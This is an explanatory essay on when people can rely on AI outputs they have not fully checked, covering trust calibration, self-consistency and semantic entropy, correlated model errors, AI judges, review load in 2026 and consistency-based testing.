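# When can people rely on AI results they have not fully checked? Consistency, explanation and selective review

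## What does it mean to rely on a result you have not checked?

To rely on a result is to act on it, for example by merging the code, publishing the proof or starting the treatment. People often do this without checking all of the result, and they did so with one another's work long before artificial intelligence. AI makes the habit harder to ignore because current systems, especially the large language models behind chat assistants and coding tools, produce answers, proofs, programs and reports faster than people can read them. Some of this work is also beyond what the person receiving it could have done.

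The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept a result, reject it or check it further. A reviewer who cannot verify everything needs some other reason to accept a result. The system might give the same answer every time, or its answers to related questions might never contradict one another. A person might be able to trace its reasoning back to the sources, a machine might have checked the steps, or a colleague might have closely examined a well-chosen part. How well any of these separates right results from wrong ones is largely an empirical question. Discussing it requires a few distinctions that researchers drew for autopilots and ship navigation, well before language models existed.

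### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004) open their review, *Trust in automation*, with cases of both kinds. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. In their account, people's beliefs about a machine influence how much they trust it, and that trust influences whether they intend to rely on it. They act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it.

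A system's trustworthiness is what it can actually do. Lee and See call a person's trust *calibrated* when it matches that capability. Trust that exceeds it (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short leads to disuse. They add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. If a model is excellent at arithmetic and poor at legal citations, someone whose trust in it is right only on average will trust it too little on arithmetic and too much on citations.

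People's general tendency to trust machines is a poor predictor of whether they will miss a failure. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Calibration compares people's trust in a system with its capability, but doesn't explain why the two match. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg define warranted trust by its cause. They argue that all trust in an AI system is trust that it will keep some contract, such as "the diagnosis is correct" or "race plays no part in the decision". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is *warranted* when that capability causes the trust. The test is to make the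 system worse or better and measure whether people's trust changes. If it doesn't, their trust was based on something other than that capability.

Their example is a user who trusts a program because its interface looks good. Well-funded teams tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so a good interface is some evidence of a good model. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, this user would trust the program just as much. So trust can be unwarranted even when the system is good, although nothing goes wrong as long as the system stays good.

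Readers used to take good prose, like a good interface, as a sign of good work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes how academic reviewers assumed that a polished manuscript reflected months of effort and that clear prose reflected clear thought. This was harmless while writing well took a lot of work. Now anyone can get competent academic prose on demand, so neither the length nor the polish of a paper separates good work from bad. The paper's proposal to take writing out of peer review altogether is drastic, but its diagnosis is hard to dispute and applies to any report that a language model writes.

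### Four outcomes and one questionnaire

Accepting a wrong result is a *false acceptance*, and refusing a right one is a *false rejection*. *Overreliance* is a narrower term than false acceptance, and means accepting wrong results that the reviewer could have caught or should have had checked. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "overreliance" more broadly, for any acceptance of incorrect advice.

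Take three invented reviewers. Each judges 100 results, and each gives the system 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire.

| Reviewer | Trust rating | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2.5% |
| Ben | 6 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Chloe | 6 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe all score 6 on the questionnaire, though their reliance differs. Ana and Ben use the same system, which is right 80 times in 100, and both accept 80 results. Ana can tell good results from bad ones. Ben accepts 80% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones, which is no better than accepting 80% at random. Chloe accepts everything from a much better system and has the lowest error rate of the three.

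Raees and Papangelis conclude from the experiments that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers can measure this only by counting decisions case by case. The evidence is limited because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

Chloe is an awkward case for this definition because her results are the best, yet she has shown no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether her trust is warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense depends on whether she would have trusted the system less had it been worse, which the table does not show. She probably would have if she chose it after seeing a careful test of its accuracy, but if she chose it because she liked its tone, she would have gone on accepting everything. Whether she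 should have checked a few results anyway depends on how serious an error would be compared with losing an hour of her time.

### Believing what one cannot check

Most people are in Chloe's position with most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some beliefs, such as relativity theory, he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to do it.

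Hardwig considers a case in which person A has good reasons to believe a proposition *p*. Person B lacks those reasons, and may be unable to conduct the inquiry behind them, assess it or even understand it. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that this makes B's belief in *p* rational.

B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A, and in particular whether A has carried out the necessary inquiry. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it, and the chain of deference has to end with somebody who has that evidence. Many philosophers would object that testimony is itself evidence. Hardwig anticipates this and answers that his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

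Hardwig considers it romantic to advise B to become informed and think for himself. Someone who tried to be intellectually independent in everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than those he could have taken from others. B can check on A by asking other experts, but he then depends on them too. Scientists rely on one another in the same way, because they lack the time or the competence to redo each other's work. A scientist will often put his name to a claim that rests partly on a collaborator's results that he could not have verified himself.

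Accepting unchecked work is ordinary, and refusing to do it would be irrational. But it is harder to justify when the work comes from a language model. People trust a cardiologist because they believe the cardiologist has done the relevant inquiry, and they can ask other physicians. A language model can produce a fluent conclusion with no inquiry behind it, so the reviewer needs a reason to think the output is right that doesn't depend on assuming the question was investigated.

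### A record in place of insight

One possible basis for relying on an unchecked result is the record of the method that produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. Philosophers call simulations *epistemically opaque* because the computation has too many steps for anyone to survey them and see why the output follows. Durán and Formanek's position, *computational reliabilism*, is a version of an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. On this view, scientists are right to trust a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process, even if they cannot see how it reached them.

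Durán later extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). He contrasts it with justification through transparency, which requires someone to reveal an algorithm's internal functions and variables and show how they lead to the output. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the idea to medicine, arguing that a diagnostic system's reliability gives doctors a reason to trust its results even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. Much of the practical case for using AI rests on the same reasoning, that a system that did well on a test will probably get its next answer right.

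A good record may be a poor guide to the next case, which may not resemble the past ones. Jacovi and Miller describe trust in a record as essentially trust in the evaluation. That trust is sound only if the evaluation cases are distributed like the cases the user will bring, that distribution does not shift much over time, and the measure of success captures what the user cares about. A medical classifier can perform well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with rarer features, even though users appear to be trusting it to do the same thing in both cases.

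Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say a system is right on 99% of routine cases and 59% of unusual ones, and the test set was nine-tenths routine. Its measured accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95.$$

A team adopts the system because of its 95% accuracy, and soon gives it the hard cases too, so that half of the work is unusual. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79, even though the system has not changed.

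A reliabilist can reply that unusual cases call for a record on unusual cases, and testers can build test sets aimed at a particular weakness. This works only if people know which cases are unusual and can check the earlier results, since a record is a count of checked cases. There is no record for work that nobody has been able to check. Even an excellent record gives a failure rate for a class of results and doesn't show whether a particular result is one of the failures.

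### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ to a prompt $q$ is therefore a product:

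$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

Repeated runs can differ because the program draws each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives "rises" a probability of 0.7 and "falls" 0.3, about three runs in ten will choose "falls", and every later token depends on that choice. Operators can lower a setting called the temperature, which makes the program draw the most likely tokens more often. Even if the program always picks the most likely token, tiny numerical differences between runs on parallel hardware can still produce different answers.

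Many current models work through a problem in a long passage of text before they answer. This passage is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The model generates it token by token, like all its output, and then generates the answer with the trace as part of the preceding text. This often improves the answer, but the trace may not be an accurate account of how the model reached it.

The basic loop that generates a model's text does not check whether a sentence is true. Developers can add checks, for example by letting the model search documents or run the code it has written, and they train models to be right more often. But the same procedure produces both true and false sentences, with the same grammar and often the same confident tone.

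### Is checking easier than producing?

None of this would trouble a reviewer who could check results easily, and there is a respectable argument that reviewers usually can. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in a great many domains. Customers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and a referee can judge in hours a paper that took far longer to research. If he is right, people can supervise systems that are better than they are.

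In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei based a prediction on the same asymmetry. A hard sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training needs a signal of success. He also noted exceptions, such as essays, where checking every statement can take longer than writing the essay.

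John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. The sudoku intuition comes from problems in NP, which computer scientists define as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Outside that class, checking can be harder than finding a solution. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, in security, someone who writes a small program may know exactly why it is safe, while a stranger given a large one has to rule out every way of breaking it.

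Both sides can be right about their own examples, so it matters which kind of task a reviewer has. Business research, for example, does not look much like sudoku. An opinion piece in Observer describes market studies whose figures and charts are all correct, but which surveyed the wrong customers or treated forty respondents as representative of a market segment. To catch these errors, a reader needs training in research methods and may need facts about the survey that the slides omit.

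Leike compares checking a thing with making it oneself. Even where he is plainly right, this may be the wrong comparison for workload, which depends on how long a person takes to check a thing relative to how long a machine takes to make the next one. Suppose a report takes a person a week to write and only an hour to check. Someone who checks eight reports a day will still cover only 8% of a system's output if it writes a hundred a day.

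Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* summarises an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, in which human capacity to check work is the scarce resource because AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people learn to check by doing the entry-level work that AI is taking over. If firms hand the checking to another AI, as they are tempted to do, the two systems can reinforce the same errors where they share assumptions.

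### What the load looks like in 2026

The most detailed evidence on review load comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 196,212 merged *pull requests* from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI, using its own label.

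Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, and approved twice as many others without comment. Such an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully.

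He and colleagues found no decline in quality on the measures they had. Developers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. Alternatively, the harm may not have surfaced yet, since these measures miss many defects, incidents and slow damage to maintainability, and the changes labelled as AI-written may be the safer ones. The data don't show which explanation is right. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually well placed because it had commercial AI tools and no limits on their use.

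Reviewers at that company could at least assume that a colleague stood behind each request. Google's open-source bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws in the company's open-source software, gave its reviewers no such assurance. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities to the programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google described a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and Google accepts some product reports through its cloud bounty.

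ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bounty in January, before Google acted. At one point they had received seven AI-generated reports within sixteen hours. Even a few reports can be a burden, because a false report of a security flaw can look just like a true one until someone who knows the code has traced it through, and that person is usually also the one who fixes the real flaws.

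Refusing all reports prevents false acceptances but guarantees false rejections, because if "the vast majority" are invalid, a minority are still valid. AI tools do find real flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in its September update. The rise began around the time the company started using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws.

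## If an AI gives the same answer every time, is it right?

A reviewer who has no time to check an answer can still run the system again. Repeated runs can give different answers, so it is natural to trust an answer more when they agree. The share of runs that give the same answer is the *sample agreement*, known in the technical literature as self-consistency. Measuring it takes computing time but no expert or answer key, which makes it attractive where reviewers are scarce.

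### Counting votes and grouping meanings

Agreement between repeated answers first became popular as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran a model many times on each problem and kept the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In one example, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. When Google's PaLM model took the most likely token at every step, it answered 40 miles. Two sampled runs did the subtraction in different ways and both got the right answer, 25 miles.

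Majority voting over 40 runs per problem raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten runs gave most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy was higher on problems where more of the runs agreed, and suggested that low agreement could show when a model's answer is unreliable. PaLM is long obsolete, but people still use agreement as a confidence score.

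Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. It is harder with free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question and had a language model judge whether one answer implied another, given the question. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The *semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

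$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and performs about as well.) If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1,

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0.

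Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and task. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy ranked the right one as safer 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy computed on the exact wording and 50% for guessing. The grouping step sometimes fails. In one case it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, so the model was rated as uncertain about a date the model had right.

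The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. But ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

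### Independent witnesses

The case for treating agreement as evidence is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The philosopher C. I. Lewis similarly argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, we should probably believe it, because they would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood by chance.

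Applied to a model, the argument looks strong. Suppose a question has four options, each run is right 60% of the time, and the errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, so that each gets 13.3%. Three independent runs all give the right answer with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. They all give the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.133³ = 0.007. So when three runs agree,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{three agree}) = \frac{0.216}{0.216 + 0.007} \approx 0.97.$$

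Now keep the average accuracy at 60% but change where the errors fall. On 30% of questions, every run gives the same wrong answer. On the other 70%, each run is right 85.7% of the time, independently of the others. Leaving out the tiny chance that runs on these ordinary questions agree on a wrong answer by accident,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{three agree}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.857^3}{0.7 \times 0.857^3 + 0.3} \approx 0.60.$$

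A single run was already right 60% of the time, so the two extra runs added nothing. If ten runs agree, the same formula, with 10 in place of 3, gives only about a 33% chance that the answer is right. The chance falls because ten runs all agree only about a fifth of the time on an ordinary question, but always agree on a trap question. In this invented case, a 9 to 1 split would be much stronger evidence for the majority answer than a unanimous vote, since it could not have come from a trap question.

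A reviewer who sees three matching answers can't tell which of these two situations produced them. The only way to find out is to test the system on questions with known answers.

Runs can agree on a wrong answer to a trap question without influencing one another, because they all come from the same model, and that model may favour a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities comes from such preferences. They measured which wrong answers a model favoured on each question in some batches of runs, simulated independent runs with those preferences, and compared the result with a batch they had held back. For five models whose parameters anyone can download, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it reproduced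 81–93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The GPT-4.1 data were collected differently, so the gap between it and the other models may not be real. If a stable preference explains most of the agreement, extra runs mainly measure that preference more precisely.

Voting also amplifies a model's preference for a particular answer, even a wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 50%, voting over many runs reduces the chance of a right answer from 30% to almost zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other.

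### How often unanimous answers are wrong

The 30% trap rate was made up. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well agreement tracks correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course put GPQA and AIME questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, 50 times per question, for a total of 265,000 samples. The rank correlation between the agreement on a question and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

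GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but benefited least from filtering out cases with low agreement. On GPQA, its agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with an error rate of 52% without the filter. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, and the same filter cut its error rate from 48% to 36%.

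Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions and ran the models again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of those questions. A model that favours an option because of its position will keep choosing that letter however many times the reviewer runs it.

The 48% figure calls for caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier analyses, and some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. When Ding reran 48 questions with the versions recorded, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than mini at the same accuracy, but the sample was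 too small to confirm that its consistency was a worse guide to correctness. A small check on Anthropic's models gave a correlation of 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, well above anything in the main study. The strength of the signal evidently varies a lot between systems, so one model's figure is not a reliable guide to another's.

A study of newer models on easier questions had more favourable results. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They varied each question rather than repeating it, for example by rewording it, reordering the options or translating it, and measured how consistent the answers were. The table compares their results with Ding's.

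| Models and questions | Share of answers with agreement of 0.8 or more | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, high-agreement answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | 77% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA (Ding) | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini told to reason first, GPQA (Ding) | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova) | 90% | 8.7% | 5.8% |

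Zhang, Gondara and Novikova stress that 60% of the errors in their data were in high-consistency answers, but 90% of all answers were high-consistency. Filtering out the less consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third, which is a useful reduction. It is more troubling that in 78% of the high-consistency errors the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Neither a stricter threshold nor more runs would remove those errors.

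### Better models and repeated errors

These repeated errors may not disappear as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine sizes of the Qwen and Llama models. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's default answer was wrong and all fifteen sampled answers matched it in meaning. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Errors that repetition can't reveal therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

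Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy could detect the self-consistent errors. It ranked a right answer as safer than one of these errors between 36% and 54% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 82–92% for errors that varied. This result is close to true by definition, because they had selected the self-consistent errors for showing no variation. But it means that a detector's average score depends heavily on how many such errors the test contains.

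Whether a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers also affects how often its wrong answers match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a trace. The parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For example, if a model gives four wrong answers and three match, three of the six possible pairs match and the chance is 0.5.

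Reasoning raised this chance for both models on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled for voting, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on a set of maths problems for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A reviewer who switches on reasoning should therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but also expect repetition to expose a smaller share of them. Althoubi tested fairly small models, and did not test whether the same holds for the largest ones.

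Signals from inside the model may reveal some errors that repetition misses. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found that probes did much better than semantic entropy on questions built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The two did about equally well on standard questions. Probes trained on one dataset worked little better than chance on another, but training them on several datasets together improved the results. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems rarely have.

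### When different models agree

All runs of one model share its tendencies, so the obvious remedy is to ask a different model, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

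Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may be an artefact of the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a very accurate model's errors because it makes few others. Some wrong options also seem more plausible than others, to people as well as to models, and the shared errors that result are a real problem for a reviewer, whatever their cause.

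Tan and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and the models had few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers and counted every question that the Qwen model consistently got wrong, including those that the Llama model got right. A second model can therefore be right on many of the questions that the first gets wrong, and still be likely to repeat the first model's mistake when it is wrong too.

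An invented example shows how overlapping errors weaken a cross-check. Two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and a reviewer accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, about 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose instead that both models give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and their remaining errors are independent. About 5.6% of the accepted answers are then wrong. The cross-check still removes nearly half of the errors, but the error rate is about fourteen times what a reviewer who assumed independence would expect.

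In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been consistently wrong on about 45.

Adding more models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models reached 84.3% accuracy on legal questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even without shared errors, and nobody knows which model is best before scoring them all. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, because if fifteen people guessed at random on a four-option test, at least one would be right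 on 98.7% of the questions on average.

Shared errors matter most when one AI grades another, now a common way to evaluate systems and screen their output. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An AI checker therefore does worst on work by a system better than itself, which is where a reviewer most needs help. Anyone who uses one should first test it on answers of known quality, separately for each system it will check, because the size of the bias depends on both the checker and the system.

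### Uses that survive

Disagreement between runs is a more dependable signal than agreement. If runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least some of them are wrong, whether or not the runs are independent. In the finance data, low-consistency answers were a tenth of the total but contained 40% of the errors. One in three of them was wrong, compared with about one in seventeen of the rest. Having a person review such answers is a sensible use of their time, but the level of agreement that should trigger a review depends on how serious errors would be and how many reviewers are available.

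Majority voting is still an easy way to improve answers when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, as on the maths problems that Wang and colleagues used. Agreement can also save computing time. In a simulation on Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers had settled used 60% fewer runs than the full 50 and made no more errors. But Ding found that using low agreement to pass questions up to GPT-4.1 did worse than giving every question to GPT-4.1 mini, because the larger model was no more accurate on these questions.

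Before relying on agreement in a new area, a team can run the system on questions with known answers, keep those on which every run agrees, and count how many it got wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend a check of this kind on a small labelled sample. It measures the error rate among the answers the team is about to accept, without requiring anyone to settle whether the runs are independent. The team has to repeat the check when the model or the questions change.

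When there are no known answers to check against, a reviewer can try to make the second attempt more independent than a rerun. The system can work from a different source document, or compute a figure with code instead of recalling it. The reviewer can also ask different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may still contradict it when answering a related question.

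## What can contradictions reveal when nobody knows the right answer?

Suppose a system gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and, in a separate session, a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Even before the tournament, we can tell that these estimates can't both be right, because a team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They start from a relation P between questions that a person can verify, such as "the first event can't happen without the second". If P holds, the true answers must stand in some relation Q, here "the second probability is at least as high as the first". A model $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

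$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong. A reviewer can tell this without knowing the right answers, so Fluri and colleagues propose the method for systems that are better at a task than the people checking them. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because two wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

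### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s. To test a program, they usually need to know the correct output. When they don't know it, they call this the *oracle problem*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces *metamorphic testing* to the computer scientist T. Y. Chen, who proposed working around the problem by comparing the outputs of related runs. Someone testing a program that squares numbers may not know the square of 8,317, but does know that −8,317 must give the same result. Passing this test doesn't show that the program is correct, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass.

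Relations between pieces of text are less exact. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests of 36 such relations on three models, including GPT-4. One relation was that paraphrasing a text should not change the model's answer. The questions came from datasets with known answers, so the researchers could also check whether the model's original answer was right.

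| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Test failed | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 34% of those that passed, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a pass. Failures were more informative, since the original answer was wrong in 48% of them, and in many of the rest the model probably got the altered question wrong. These error rates may be too high because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected valid answers that were worded differently. Each result also covers only one relation, and checking several would catch more errors.

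The three researchers checked 967 of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms came mostly from the step that altered the text. In one case it misspelled "capital" so badly that the question no longer made sense. A contradiction proves an error only if the inputs are related in the way the tester assumes, and somebody has to check this when the inputs are paraphrases.

### The same chess position, turned round

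Chess engines are far better at chess than the people who might check them, but the correct ratings of some positions are exactly related. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source engine. Leela rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Only pawns and castling depend on the orientation of the board, so in a position without either, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.

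They generated 200,000 positions of this kind, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's ratings. This difference exceeded 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. They also ran other checks on 400,000 positions from real games, such as comparing the ratings before and after a move that was the only legal one. The rate in these checks was between 0.01% and 0.2%, depending on the check. These rates are a better guide to ordinary play, where positions without pawns are rare.

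Some of the rare errors were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. When Fluri and colleagues played that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

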